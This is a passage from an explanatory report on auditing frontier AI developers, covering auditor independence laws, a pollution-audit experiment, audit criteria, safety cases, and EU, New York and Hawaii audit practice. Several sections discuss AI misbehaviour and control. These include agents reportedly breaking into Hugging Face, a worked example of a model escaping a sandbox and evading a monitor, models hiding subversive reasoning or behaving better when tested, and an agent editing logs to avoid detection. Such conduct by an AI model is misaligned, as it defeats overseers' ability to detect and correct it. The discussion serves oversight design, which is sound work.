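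Trump called the accord "morally binding," but it creates no legal requirement, sets no penalties and gives no federal agency the job of supervising compliance. The signatories later agreed on a December 31 deadline for hiring an auditor, but a company that missed it would not be breaking the law. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the deal as "police yourselves."

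The signatories also left the third layer very open. The accord does not specify who counts as independent, what qualifications an auditor needs, or whether anyone outside the company will see the report. It names no government-appointed auditor and no common testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies will meet regularly to develop standards, so they will have a large say in how outsiders judge them. The accord sets no procedure for the board committee to follow if an auditor finds something serious and managers disagree.

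The signatories wrote that it may eventually make sense to turn the four layers into law. To do so, legislators would have to decide how independent the external auditor must be, and they could start with the rules Illinois and California have already adopted.

### How independent the auditor must be

The Illinois General Assembly put its rules on auditors' independence in the same section as the audit requirement. In California, according to CalMatters, AB 1405 contains the rules for registered auditors and SB 813 those for IVOs.

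| | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 | California SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial interests | Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other | No financial, business, employment or other tie that would reasonably be expected to impair independence or objectivity | IVOs must manage financial conflicts and must not depend on the company for operations or management |
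| Fees that depend on the result | Banned | No express ban | Banned |
| Auditing one's own work | No express rule | Banned if the auditor had a material part in designing, developing, implementing or operating what the audit covers | No express rule |
| Recent employment | No express rule, but the report must disclose conflicts of interest | Nobody may work on the audit who, in the previous 12 months, had a job at the company with material responsibility for its subject | No express rule |

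The SB 813 column lists criteria that California's Government Operations Agency must consider when designating IVOs, and the agency could add stricter ones. Mondaq describes IVO designation as a tier on top of registration under AB 1405, so an IVO that conducts covered audits should have to meet both sets of rules once registration becomes mandatory.

Suppose the engineer who wrote the hypothetical developer's software for granting tools left eight months ago and joined an audit firm. California would not let the firm put her on an audit of that software. Illinois has no express rule against it, but it requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards, which may rule it out in practice. If she did work on the audit, the report would have to disclose her conflict of interest. Readers might then discount her conclusions, but they would still depend on someone judging her own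 work.

California is weaker on restricting which jobs auditors can take after the audit. An earlier version of AB 1405 barred auditors from accepting a job with the company for 12 months after they finished. The final law, as CalMatters reproduces it, bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit. An auditor hoping for a large salary at the company could apply as soon as the report is signed. The 12-month ban would have removed an incentive to please the company, though legislators may have worried that it would discourage scarce experts from becoming auditors.

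AB 1405 exempts licensed accountants from its independence rules if they comply with their profession's own standards, so they don't have to follow two similar codes. If California's AI agency decides that an accountant has broken the law, it must notify the state's Board of Accountancy, which investigates.

The differences could matter for Faculty, which Anthropic has named as a paid evaluator and whose owner, Accenture, was already Anthropic's business partner. AB 1405 expressly covers business relationships that would reasonably be expected to impair independence. The Illinois Act covers only a "financial interest," which it does not define, so whether it covers this partnership could depend on the partnership's terms.

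None of the three laws bars a developer from choosing its own auditor or requires it to change auditors periodically. The auditor in the earlier example, who could lose $4 million in future fees by writing an unfavorable report, could satisfy every rule in the table.

### When polluters paid their auditors

The best evidence on this conflict comes from a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, by the economists Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, studied environmental audits of industrial plants there. The plants normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution.

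The existing system was "largely corrupted." Auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal standard, although true emissions were typically higher. Auditors reported that 7% of plants violated the standard for particulate matter, tiny particles that damage health, but Duflo and colleagues found that 59% did.

A clean report was weak evidence that a plant obeyed the law. Among 100 plants with those rates, auditors would report 7 violators when there were really 59. Even if all 7 reports were correct, the other 52 violators would be among the 93 plants with clean reports, so at least 56% of those plants would be breaking the law. The rate among all plants was 59%, so a clean report should have lowered a neighbor's estimate of the chance that a plant was breaking the law by three percentage points at most.

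The researchers then changed the market for audits to give auditors an incentive to report accurately. They compared plants under the new system, the treatment group, with plants under the old one. This comparison provides much stronger evidence than a change in pollution after a reform, which might be due to a change in fuel prices or a slow year for industry.

Auditors in the treatment group reported more truthfully and falsely passed a much smaller share of plants. The plants also reduced their emissions, which matters more to the people who breathe the air. This reduction was not guaranteed, because plants could have accepted worse reports and kept polluting. Presumably many found it cheaper to clean up once they could no longer count on a false pass.

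Duflo and colleagues concluded that better incentives for third-party auditors can improve their reporting and make regulation more effective. Their experiment is good evidence against relying on professional pride to keep auditors honest when the client chooses and pays them. It is also encouraging, because private auditors became more honest when their incentives changed, without Gujarat having to replace them all with government inspectors.

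### What AI lacks

A second inspector can measure particulate emissions at the same plant and compare the result with the first auditor's reading and the legal standard. No instrument measures the probability of an AI catastrophe, so when two IVOs' estimates differ, a regulator can't tell from the numbers alone whether one of them was trying to please the client.

False readings in Gujarat also clustered just below the standard, which made them easier to spot than an auditor's slanted judgment about whether safeguards are "adequate".

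There are also far fewer frontier developers than factories. Suppose a regulator randomly chose two of five developers for a new audit system and then ranked all five by the accuracy of their audits. Even if the new system did nothing, the chosen two would rank first and second one time in 10 by chance, because there are 10 ways to choose two developers from five. So even the best possible ranking would be weak evidence that the system worked.

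But AI auditors also check some things that are as measurable as smoke, such as the hypothetical developer's test dates. The lesson from Gujarat therefore applies best to audits of whether a company kept specific promises.

The difference affects how often a regulator would need to recheck an auditor's work. Suppose a lenient report is worth $4 million to the auditor in future fees, as in the earlier example, and an auditor caught being lenient loses $20 million in other business. The regulator rechecks a share *q* of audits, and each recheck exposes a lenient report with probability *d*. Leniency then costs the auditor more than it gains if

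q × d × $20 million > $4 million, or q × d > 0.2.

| What the auditor checked | Chance that a recheck exposes leniency (*d*) | Share of audits to recheck (*q*) |
|---|---|---|
| Dates in preserved logs | Nearly 100% | Just over 20% |
| Quality of a safety test | 40% | More than 50% |
| Whether catastrophic risk is acceptable | 15% | Even 100% would not be enough |

These probabilities are invented, but they show why it matters that auditors check something measurable. For the vaguest judgments, the regulator would have to raise the penalty or reduce what the auditor gains from pleasing the client.

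### Separating the auditor from the fee

ARI's blueprint includes measures to reduce that gain. Developers would pay for examinations through a fund that the regulator runs, rather than paying IVOs directly. They would also have to change IVOs periodically, and there would be limits on staff moving between IVOs and the companies they examine. Rotation weakens the incentive to please a client, because an IVO that must leave after three years can lose at most three years of fees by displeasing the developer.

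A fund alone would not be enough, because an IVO paid by the regulator could still try to please a developer in order to be chosen again. In the second phase of ARI's plan, the developer would still choose its IVO, and in the third it would choose one of the two. The government would assign the other, which would help more because that IVO would not need the developer's favor. ARI wants any marked difference between the two assessments to prompt a review, and an IVO that had acted in bad faith could lose its accreditation.

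ARI would cap the share of revenue that an IVO can get from any one developer and adjust the cap to the size of the market. The adjustment is necessary because there are few developers. An IVO with five clients that pay equal amounts and no other work gets 20% of its revenue from each. Under a 15% cap it would need at least seven such clients, and there might not be seven developers to examine. Large accounting and consulting firms could easily meet the cap because they have thousands of other customers, but they are also more likely to sell something else to an AI company.

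IVOs would also face more legal liability as people came to rely on them. ARI might give them limited protection while the government was examining the same risks, partly to encourage new firms to enter the market. That protection would shrink once IVOs did most of the examining. A good result would never give a developer immunity, so it could still be sued if its model hurt someone.

The regulator would also inspect the IVOs' work. ARI takes this idea from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which supervises the auditors of US public companies. Private firms would do the routine work, and government inspectors would check whether they did it properly.

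An inspector reviewing an audit of the hypothetical developer could ask for the 24 dates and repeat the comparison in an afternoon. An IVO's judgment that the remaining risk was acceptable would be harder to check. The inspector could confirm that the IVO had looked at the right evidence, considered other explanations and recorded its reasons, but the judgment could still be wrong.

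## How to audit when no fixed specification exists

There is no agreed standard for what makes a frontier model safe or how to train one safely, whereas a bridge inspector can use a load rating and an accountant can use accounting rules. An auditor can establish that the hypothetical developer finished three of its 12 cyber tests only after staff had begun using the models with tools, but how bad that is depends on what the auditor compares it with.

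Illinois tells auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards, but these don't fill the gap. They govern how auditors work, such as how much evidence they collect. They would help an auditor check the 24 dates properly, but they contain no rule about when a cyber test is due. The law firm Cooley points out that AI audits also differ from the financial and privacy audits companies know, because they involve complex judgments about model safety and the effectiveness of safeguards. Experts can't simply write the missing rules, because there is little agreement, according to CDT, about the key risks or how they might arise.

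### What makes a criterion suitable

Accountants have a test for this. Under ISAE 3000, the assurance standard, an auditor needs suitable criteria, and the people relying on the report must be able to see them. ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, explains the five characteristics of suitable criteria:

- **Relevance:** they help the report's users make decisions.
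- **Completeness:** they don't omit factors that could change the conclusion.
- **Reliability:** similarly qualified auditors get reasonably consistent results in similar circumstances.
- **Neutrality:** they lead to conclusions free from bias.
- **Understandability:** users won't interpret them in significantly different ways.

A law that said only "frontier models must be safe" would be relevant to everyone, but an auditor could not use it. People mean different things by "safe," so the requirement would not be understandable and therefore would not be reliable either.

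The FRONTIER Act's benchmark, which weighs a model's benefits against its catastrophic risk, is easier to understand. But it does badly on reliability, since competent IVOs could estimate that risk very differently, and on completeness, since it may leave out smaller harms.

A developer's own framework has nearly the opposite problem. Auditors will probably agree on whether the company ran a test before a given date, but the company chose which tests to promise, so the criteria may be reliable without being neutral or complete.

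A company can't make up for unsuitable criteria by buying a lighter audit. ICAEW says that criteria unsuitable for reasonable assurance are also unsuitable for limited assurance, which involves less work. The auditor still needs something to compare the evidence with.

ICAEW also suggests that auditors check whether a law is too vague by asking whether two materially different accounts of the same facts could both be "properly prepared" under it. Suppose a law required the hypothetical developer to describe its cyber testing. One account might say that it tested all 12 models, and another that staff used three of them with tools before the tests were finished. If both accounts would satisfy the law, the auditor needs something more specific to audit against.

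In that case, ICAEW recommends that managers write a *basis of preparation*, which explains how they applied the law to their company and why. The auditor then uses both the law and this document as the criteria. This is sensible, but it again lets the company write part of the standard. The auditor still has to consider whether the result is suitable, and a conscientious one would reject a definition of "tested" that let the company put off testing indefinitely.

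### Promises, procedures and peers

Some company promises are precise enough to audit. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI set a 30-minute target for issuing an alert once its monitoring system flags a concern, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Alerts about likely violations of critical security boundaries go to safety, security and research teams. If the teams can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

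Once an auditor had settled what counts as a "likely" violation, they could check this promise mostly by comparing timestamps. But the promise mainly concerns speed. A monitor that missed half of all serious violations could still meet the 30-minute target every time, so the auditor would also need a criterion for how many violations the monitor should catch. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* lists the level of detail in developers' frameworks among the choices California has to make in carrying out its frontier AI law.

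Another substitute is a process standard such as ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organization. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the company's approach as "informed by" standards that include ISO 42001. An audit against that wording would be hard to fail, because even slight use of a standard could count as being informed by it.

A company that fully adopts a process standard may still need to make it more specific before an audit. For example, ICAEW does not consider ISO/IEC 27001, a well-known information security standard, suitable for assurance on its own. The company first has to convert it into *control objectives*, which state what its controls must achieve. "Manage access to sensitive information" might become "only people on the approved list can copy model weights." An auditor can compare that list with the access logs.

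This works well for security, where people know many of the right objectives, but less well for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release. A process standard can require the company to set a threshold, record its reasons and review the threshold every year. The company could do all of this carefully and still choose a terrible threshold.

Auditors could also compare a developer with its peers. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists what developers' policies have in common. For example, these policies typically provide for evaluations during training and both before and after deployment. An auditor who found that one company never tested its models after release could ask why it differed from the others.

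But comparing developers with their peers sets a low standard if all of them are careless, which they may be. Suppose five developers spend 100, 80, 60, 40 and 20 hours testing each model, and the auditor requires the median of 60. If all five halve their testing, the median falls to 30 hours and the same three companies pass. A fixed list of the best existing provisions, like the one Stelling and colleagues used, would be harder to weaken. Neither method helps much with the most advanced developer, which may face a danger before it has any peers to compare with.

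### Why a number is less help than it seems

A numerical risk limit is clear, like a bridge's load rating, but hard to verify through testing alone. Suppose a regulator required that a model cause a serious security breach in fewer than 1 in 100,000 uses. An auditor who relied only on tests would need about 300,000 independent trials without a breach to be 95% confident that the model met the limit. The trials would also have to resemble real use, which is hard to arrange for something as varied as a general-purpose AI system.

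Nobody can run such trials for a true catastrophe, so the auditor would have to estimate the probability from indirect evidence and then compare that very imprecise estimate with the precise limit.

OpenAI has proposed limits on capability instead, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want shared standards to restrict how far AI systems can exceed human abilities. The limits could change as safety techniques improve. Companies would have to show they had adequate safeguards before a model passed a set threshold.

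OpenAI would base the thresholds partly on *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. If a model gives the correct pieces probabilities p₁ to p_N, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

A model that always gives the correct piece a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4. If that probability rises to 1/2, perplexity falls to 2. Lower perplexity is better, so a model would cross a threshold by falling below it.

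Perplexity is a real measurement, unlike most estimates of catastrophic risk, but it has limited relevance as an audit criterion. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that it doesn't capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A developer could therefore make a model considerably more dangerous without changing its perplexity.

Pachocki also concedes that the values are hard to compare between labs. OpenAI published its models' perplexity over time, but outsiders can't verify the figures because they come from the company's internal code. An auditor with deep access could at least rerun the calculation. Using perplexity alongside other evaluations, as OpenAI proposes, would help. Even so, a capability threshold can only determine when an auditor should ask for more evidence of safety, and someone still has to judge that evidence.

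### Making the developer argue its case

A developer can present the evidence in a *safety case*, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope.

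In a safety case, the developer has to explain why it thinks its system is safe enough, and a reviewer looks for flaws in the argument. This suits a field without a fixed specification because the developer can use any tests and safeguards it can defend. *Safety cases for frontier AI* treats "safe enough" as equivalent to "does not pose unacceptable risk," so somebody still has to decide how much risk is acceptable. The advantage of a safety case is that its objectives have to state this decision, so a reviewer can object to it.

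Suppose the hypothetical developer makes this case for one of its models:

- **Claim:** Staff can give the model tools without an unacceptable risk that it will attack another company's computers.
- **Argument:** The model runs in a sandbox, a computing environment isolated from everything else. If it escapes, a monitor will alert staff, who will stop it in time.
- **Evidence:** The model failed to escape in 300 attempts, and the monitor caught 90 of 100 staged attacks.

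A reviewer might begin with the claim. It does not define "unacceptable," so no evidence could prove it false. It covers attacks on other companies but not sabotage of the developer's own research. It also covers only one model, and the reviewer should ask whether it still applies after another month of training.

To attack the argument, the reviewer assumes that all the evidence is correct and asks whether the claim follows. With no escapes in 300 attempts, the developer can be about 95% confident that the chance of escape is below 1%. The monitor missed 10% of the staged attacks. The developer multiplies 1% by 10% to get an upper estimate of 0.1% for the chance of an unnoticed escape.

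That calculation assumes the sandbox and the monitor fail independently. A model clever enough to escape a sandbox is probably also better than average at hiding from a monitor. If the monitor misses half of the models that escape, the figure rises to 0.5%, five times the developer's estimate.

Auditors also need to consider what "in time" means. Under OpenAI's targets, up to an hour could pass between the monitoring system raising a concern and staff pausing the activity. That might be fast enough to stop a slow theft of data, but not an attack that takes 20 minutes.

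The reviewer then examines the evidence, asking whether the 300 attempts were as determined as a real one would be, whether the model recognized that it was being tested and behaved better than usual, and whether the developer chose 100 staged attacks that its monitor was good at catching. The reviewer should also check the dates, because if a safety case relied on one of the three late cyber tests, the results weren't available when it was needed.

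Apollo Research will examine four real claims of this kind at OpenAI, according to thezvi:

1. Training didn't give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
2. Strong tests don't elicit subversion.
3. Models haven't attempted it during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

The third claim depends heavily on the fourth. OpenAI might have seen no attempts because there were none, or because its monitors couldn't detect them. If Apollo found that models can hide this kind of reasoning, the lack of observed attempts during internal use would be much less reassuring.

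### When a safety case becomes paperwork

A developer that sets out to argue that its model is safe will usually succeed. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases?* includes the objection that asking developers to argue for safety encourages motivated reasoning instead of an objective assessment of risk. The people writing a safety case often want to launch the model, and they know which conclusion their managers want.

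The Nimrod Review, a British inquiry into the loss of a military aircraft, criticized safety cases written merely as paperwork. A long document full of diagrams and test results can make everyone assume that somebody else has thought about the danger. An auditor who checked only that the document existed and that the right people had signed it would reinforce that assumption.

Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, expects most of the value of safety cases to come from clearer thinking by the researchers who write them. He gives the example of a fault too rare for evaluations to reveal but common enough to appear once people use the model. If a fault occurs once in 10,000 uses, a developer that runs 1,000 tests has about a 90% chance of missing it. If people then use the model a million times a day, the fault will occur about 100 times daily. A researcher who has to write "our tests show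 that the model never does this" may notice that 1,000 tests are too few to support the claim.

This benefit disappears if a company gives the job to someone whose task is to produce a document. To guard against that, an auditor could ask what the developer changed because of its safety case. If the developer changed nothing for any model, either its safeguards were excellent from the start or nobody was using the safety case to look for problems.

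### OpenAI's proposal for training

On September 29, 2026, OpenAI published guidelines under which companies would prepare structured safety documents before frontier reinforcement learning. OpenAI would like these documents to become full safety cases, but calls that goal an "aspirational north star." It acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as safety cases in aviation or nuclear power, because new capabilities bring complex behavior that developers have not seen before.

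The technical guidelines cover alignment, containment and monitoring, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Developers would clean up training tasks that reward cheating and track whether models recognize when someone is testing them. Developers would also repeatedly attack their own sandboxes to find gaps. A live monitoring system would contact a person on call and automatically pause a dangerous training run.

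OpenAI also wants developers to record what agents do in logs that nobody can edit afterward. This would be very useful to an auditor, because a log that an agent or employee could change is weak evidence, especially about an incident in which the agent was trying to avoid detection.

Under OpenAI's proposal, several senior managers would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the training run. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, an account from a Chinese technology site, lists the research head or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist as reviewers. Managers in charge of a run would also answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. This could make them take the case seriously or discourage them from admitting that it had failed. An auditor should ask whether anyone has ever used the veto.

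To counter motivated reasoning, the guidelines also provide for written dissents before a run, in which people describe how it might go wrong. Thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomed the list and thought following all of it would be a great improvement, but doubted it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. Thezvi also worried about OpenAI's habit of listing risks. A developer could work through every item and still have no argument that the list is sufficient or covers every danger.

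Thezvi would also count an attempt at misbehavior as an incident even if a safeguard blocked it or the model gave up for strategic reasons. If a developer records only successful escapes, auditors will find no incidents in its log until a safeguard fails.

The September guidelines covered only reinforcement learning and would not have applied to staff using models internally, where the hypothetical developer went wrong. By November 18, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before outside release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A review before internal use could have caught the three late tests.

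OpenAI adds that its Safety Advisory Group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board "may" review and oversee these decisions. An auditor couldn't record a finding if they never reviewed any. OpenAI would have to say which decisions always go to them before an auditor could use the review as a criterion.

### Four conclusions from the same dates

An auditor could judge the hypothetical finding by any of several criteria. Every row of this table uses the same facts. The limits, rivals' practices and risk estimates are invented.

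| Criterion | How it applies to the three late tests | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own promise to test every model before staff use it with tools | Staff used three of 12 models too early | The developer broke its promise |
| Peer practice, if rivals test only before public release | The developer finished all 12 tests before release | No finding; the developer looks stricter than its rivals |
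| A limit of 1% on the yearly chance that an untested model causes a serious attack | There were 34 days of untested use. At a risk of 0.02% a day, the total is about 0.7%; at 0.05% a day, it is about 1.7% | Pass or fail, depending on the estimate |
| A safety case claiming that staff always know a model's hacking ability before giving it tools | The claim was false for three models | The case fails for all 12 models until the developer shows what makes staff wait for the test |

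The last conclusion is the harshest because it affects even the nine models that the developer tested on time. If nothing in the software made staff wait for the tests, those tests may have been on time only by luck. The late tests would barely weaken a safety case that relied on the sandbox instead.

The auditor should settle the criteria and definitions before looking at the dates, because a developer that could choose its criterion afterwards would prefer to be compared with its rivals. The report should state them next to each conclusion. The auditor can use more than one criterion. The developer's promise is the best one for judging whether the tests were late, and the safety case is better for working out how much danger the delay created.

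### Europe's platform audits

The European Union has already tried yearly audits without settled criteria. Under its Digital Services Act (DSA), the largest online platforms and search engines must hire an independent auditor at least once a year. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) describes long-running doubts about the reliability of the data platforms publish about themselves, which led to calls for verification. Nineteen providers published the first audit reports at the end of 2024.

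The platforms supply the benchmarks. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) calls their disclosure one of the audit reports' few useful features. Readers can at least see what each auditor compared the platform with.

Under the EU's audit rules, which Eurlexa reproduces, an auditor can criticize a platform's benchmarks and still find that the platform complied. An opinion is "positive" if the auditor concludes with reasonable assurance that the platform complied with an obligation. It is "positive with comments" if the auditor reaches the same conclusion but remarks on the platform's benchmarks, or recommends improvements that don't substantively affect the conclusion.

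*From Ambiguity to Accountability* (Chapman, 2025) compared the first round of audits to financial auditing without standard definitions or procedures. The results depended on which firm did the audit and how it interpreted key terms. EY audited Facebook and Instagram, while KPMG audited TikTok (*Beyond the Checkbox*, 2026), so if Instagram did better than TikTok on some obligation, a reader couldn't easily tell whether the difference came from the platforms or the auditors.

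This happened even with a fairly simple duty. Platforms must let users declare that a post is commercial, such as one a company paid an influencer to write, and show that declaration to other users. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared the reports on eight platforms and found significant variation in how the reports documented compliance. Auditors are unlikely to be more consistent when they assess catastrophic risk.

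The closest parallel to a frontier AI framework is the DSA's requirement that platforms assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of their services. According to DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025), most first-round audit opinions on these duties were positive or positive with comments, and only the platform X received any negative ones.

Auditors mostly checked whether a platform had documented its risk assessment, linked the risks it identified to safeguards, and written policies that broadly matched the law's formal requirements. A favorable opinion therefore gave readers little reason to think the risks were low.

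The auditors issued disclaimers for four other providers, declining to give an opinion. The European Commission was investigating all four for possible breaches of the same duties. The auditors had reason to be cautious, since their opinions might have conflicted with the Commission's findings a few months later. But this left the public with the least information about the platforms that most concerned the regulator.

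The results across the first two rounds look contradictory at first:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms and search engines in the audit cycle | 19 | 23 |
| Overall results | Every report except Wikipedia's contained negative conclusions | 19 negative, 1 positive (Stripchat), 1 positive with comments (Snapchat) |
| Positive opinions | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative opinions | 11% | 6% |

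Nearly every platform did badly overall, although only a small share of opinions were negative. The platform counts come from Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* (2026), and the percentages come from KPMG's *2024/2025 Digital Services Act Audit Report Analysis* (2026).

Both can be true because each platform has many obligations. Suppose it has 50, each with a 6% chance of a negative opinion, and a single negative opinion is enough to make the overall result negative. If the opinions are independent, the chance of at least one is

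1 − 0.94^50 ≈ 95%.

At 11%, it would be more than 99%. An overall grade that almost every platform fails does little to distinguish one with a single trivial gap from one that ignores the law. A frontier AI audit that gave a single verdict on 50 promises would have the same problem.

KPMG calls the change from 2024 to 2025 a steady improvement in audit outcomes. Platforms may well have complied better after a year of practice. They may also have learned to write benchmarks they could meet, or auditors may have grown more comfortable with existing benchmarks. The 2025 figures include platforms missing from the first round, and KPMG is one of the auditors. To find out whether compliance improved, someone would have to judge the same platforms against the same benchmarks in both years.

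Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, as thezvi reports. OpenAI has also called for international standards with "shared definitions of high-quality evidence," according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. Shared criteria would make audits of different companies easier to compare. But if the companies write the criteria, they will still need to be checked for neutrality, and a weak criterion would apply to several developers at once.

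### Hiring tools in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 requires audits of a much narrower subject, bias in automated hiring tools. An auditor can measure one kind of bias by comparing selection rates. If a tool recommends 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the women's selection rate is 75% of the men's. Two auditors with the same records should get the same ratio.

They could still disagree about whether 75% is acceptable, or whether the 200 applicants were typical. The calculation also helps only if employers have it done. A city inspector who reads the published audits learns nothing about employers that use a hiring tool but never commission an audit, so the city also has to find out who uses the tools.

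## How Hawaii rates, tracks and reports findings on state computer projects

Hawaii pays outside reviewers to examine some of its large computer projects, such as replacements for its old child support and business registration systems, while contractors are still building them. The reviewers rate the severity of each problem they find, track it from month to month and write reports that the state must send to its legislature. These projects have little to do with frontier AI, but Hawaii has years of experience rating problems, tracking them and reporting them to lawmakers, and AI auditors have almost none.

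The state calls these reviews *independent verification and validation* (IV&V). Verification means checking whether a system meets its requirements, and validation means checking whether it serves its purpose. For example, a new child support system passes verification if it calculates every payment to the cent, as its contract requires. It still fails validation if caseworkers need 20 minutes to open each family's file, even if the contract sets no time limit.

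### The ten-day rule

The rules are in section 27-43.6 of the Hawaii Revised Statutes, *Additional duties of the chief information officer* (2021). The state's chief information officer chooses which executive-branch projects need IV&V, including those of the education department and the University of Hawaii. The department responsible for a chosen project must cooperate with the reviewers. Their reports go to the chief information officer, who must send each one to the legislature within ten days of receiving it. The state also posts the reports online.

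The statute leaves some large gaps. It sets no deadline for getting a report to the chief information officer, so the ten days can start months late. It doesn't require anyone to fix what the reviewers find, nor does it require legislators to respond. It defines IV&V as checking that a product follows "customer requirements" and is "well-engineered," which describes verification more than validation.

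For the child support project, the attorney general's department hired both the contractor, Protech, and the reviewer, Accuity. This is better than letting Protech pay for its own review, because the department wants to know if Protech is falling behind, though it may not want the legislature to know.

That conflict has caused trouble in Hawaii before. AdvanTech, a consultant on the $60 million modernization of the state's tax computers, said tax officials had told it which subjects "should and should not" appear in its reports, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. The officials had also asked for changes before publication. The state then terminated AdvanTech's $1.4 million contract.

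Accuity handles comments more openly in its reports on the child support project. Each report has an appendix that logs the comments on the draft, so readers can see what people wanted changed.

### Inside one monthly report

*Monthly IV&V Review Report* (Muraoka and Rose, 2025) covers the child support project for September 2025. The project is moving a system called KEIKI off the state's old mainframe computer. A one-page dashboard shows the project as 77% complete, with $5.0 million invoiced out of $6.4 million, nine open findings (which the reviewers call "observations") and 12 open recommendations. The reviewers warn beside the 77% figure that they can't validate it because the project schedule leaves out some activities.

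The reviewers then grade three areas:

- **People**, meaning the team, stakeholders and culture, got green. The agency and Protech were cooperating well.
- **Process**, meaning how they plan and carry out the work, got yellow, mainly because two rounds of testing overlapped and both were producing defects.
- **Technology**, meaning the system, its data and its security, also got yellow. Staff had not finished testing how the system would recover from a disaster, for example.

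The green rating for people was generous. On September 30, a communication failure during month-end processing left the agency without refreshed data. Muraoka and Rose expected the repair to occupy about 20% of the agency's IT staff for up to several weeks, while those staff were also supposed to keep testing.

An appendix defines the colors, which the reviewers call *criticality ratings*. Public Consulting Group (2025) reviews the state's business registration project. It uses the same three levels but defines them differently and also applies them to individual findings.

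| Rating | Muraoka and Rose, for an area or the whole project | Public Consulting Group |
|---|---|---|
| High (red) | Significant, severe deficiencies that need immediate action | A possible substantial impact on quality, scope, cost or schedule; major disruption is likely and the consequences would be unacceptable |
| Medium (yellow) | Deficiencies that merit attention and a timely response | A possible moderate impact; some disruption is likely |
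| Low (green) | On track, with minimal deficiencies | A possible slight impact; minimal disruption is likely |

Accuity also uses a gray rating for areas where the reviewers lack enough information to reach a conclusion. This is a good idea, because without it a reviewer might give a green rating to an area nobody had examined.

Accuity also gives each finding a *severity rating* of high, moderate or low. Its reviewers first decide whether the finding is a *risk*, which has not happened yet, or an *issue*, which has. They rate a risk by its probability and impact, and an issue by its impact. To choose the overall color, they consider these ratings, how urgent the problems are and how long they would take to fix. This requires judgment, so two reviewers could choose different colors for the same findings.

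Some entries get no severity rating. A *positive* observation records something that went well. A *preliminary concern* is a possible risk that needs more analysis, which lets reviewers raise a worry before they can prove it. But a reader who looks only at the high ratings will miss these concerns.

### How a finding gets closed

The new finding in September was a preliminary concern. The agency and Protech had signed a memorandum listing 67 untested batch jobs (programs that process many records at once) and eight other deadlines. The project schedule, which staff reviewed every week, didn't clearly show any of these. Muraoka and Rose described the problem, cited a project-management standard, explained that staff could miss deadlines they couldn't see, and recommended adding the work to the schedule. Government auditors write findings in much the same form.

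By the following April, the concern had become a moderate-severity risk with four numbered recommendations, according to Rose's *Monthly IV&V Review Report* (2026). Three had been closed. Rose acknowledged that defect tracking had improved but kept the fourth open because staff still weren't consistently linking the most serious defects to dates in the schedule.

One closure is less impressive. The reviewers had recommended checking whether any of the work due by December 18 could delay the whole project. Rose closed this recommendation because the agency had accepted the last of the work on April 29, more than four months after the deadline, when the advice was no longer useful. A reader who saw only the word "closed" might assume that someone had followed the recommendation.

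Reviewers can also close a finding too early. In May 2024 they closed an October 2023 finding about weak project management because the project managers were "working more collaboratively." They reopened one recommendation in December 2024 and two more in May 2025, when the project was 54 days behind with no slack left. Better cooperation didn't prove that the schedule was realistic. The reviewers kept the finding's history in the log, so readers could see that the first fix hadn't lasted.

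### Fourteen months of yellow

Accuity's *Monthly IV&V Review Report* (2025) for February came out after the subcontractor responsible for testing had abruptly left the project. The table covers the project from then until April 2026. The last column shows the number of days from the end of the month to the date of the letter sending the report to legislators.

| Month | New findings | Open findings | Closed findings | Overall rating | Reported progress | Invoiced, of $6.4 million | Expected launch | Days to letter |
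|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 0 | 8 | 1 | Yellow | 66% | $4.0 million | September 2025 | 27 |
| June 2025 | 1 | 8 | 0 | Yellow, worsening | 73% | $4.4 million, before June's invoice | October 26, 2025 | 38 |
| September 2025 | 1 | 9 | 0 | Yellow, improving | 77% | $5.0 million | March 3, 2026 | 43 |
| April 2026 | 0 | 3 | 0 | Yellow | 91% | $5.7 million | July 3, 2026 | 76 |

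The ratings for process and technology were yellow in all four reports, and the rating for people was green in at least the last three, while the expected launch slipped by more than nine months. A legislator who followed only the overall color would have seen no change, because yellow covered everything from a project with a few problems to one that had missed three launch dates.

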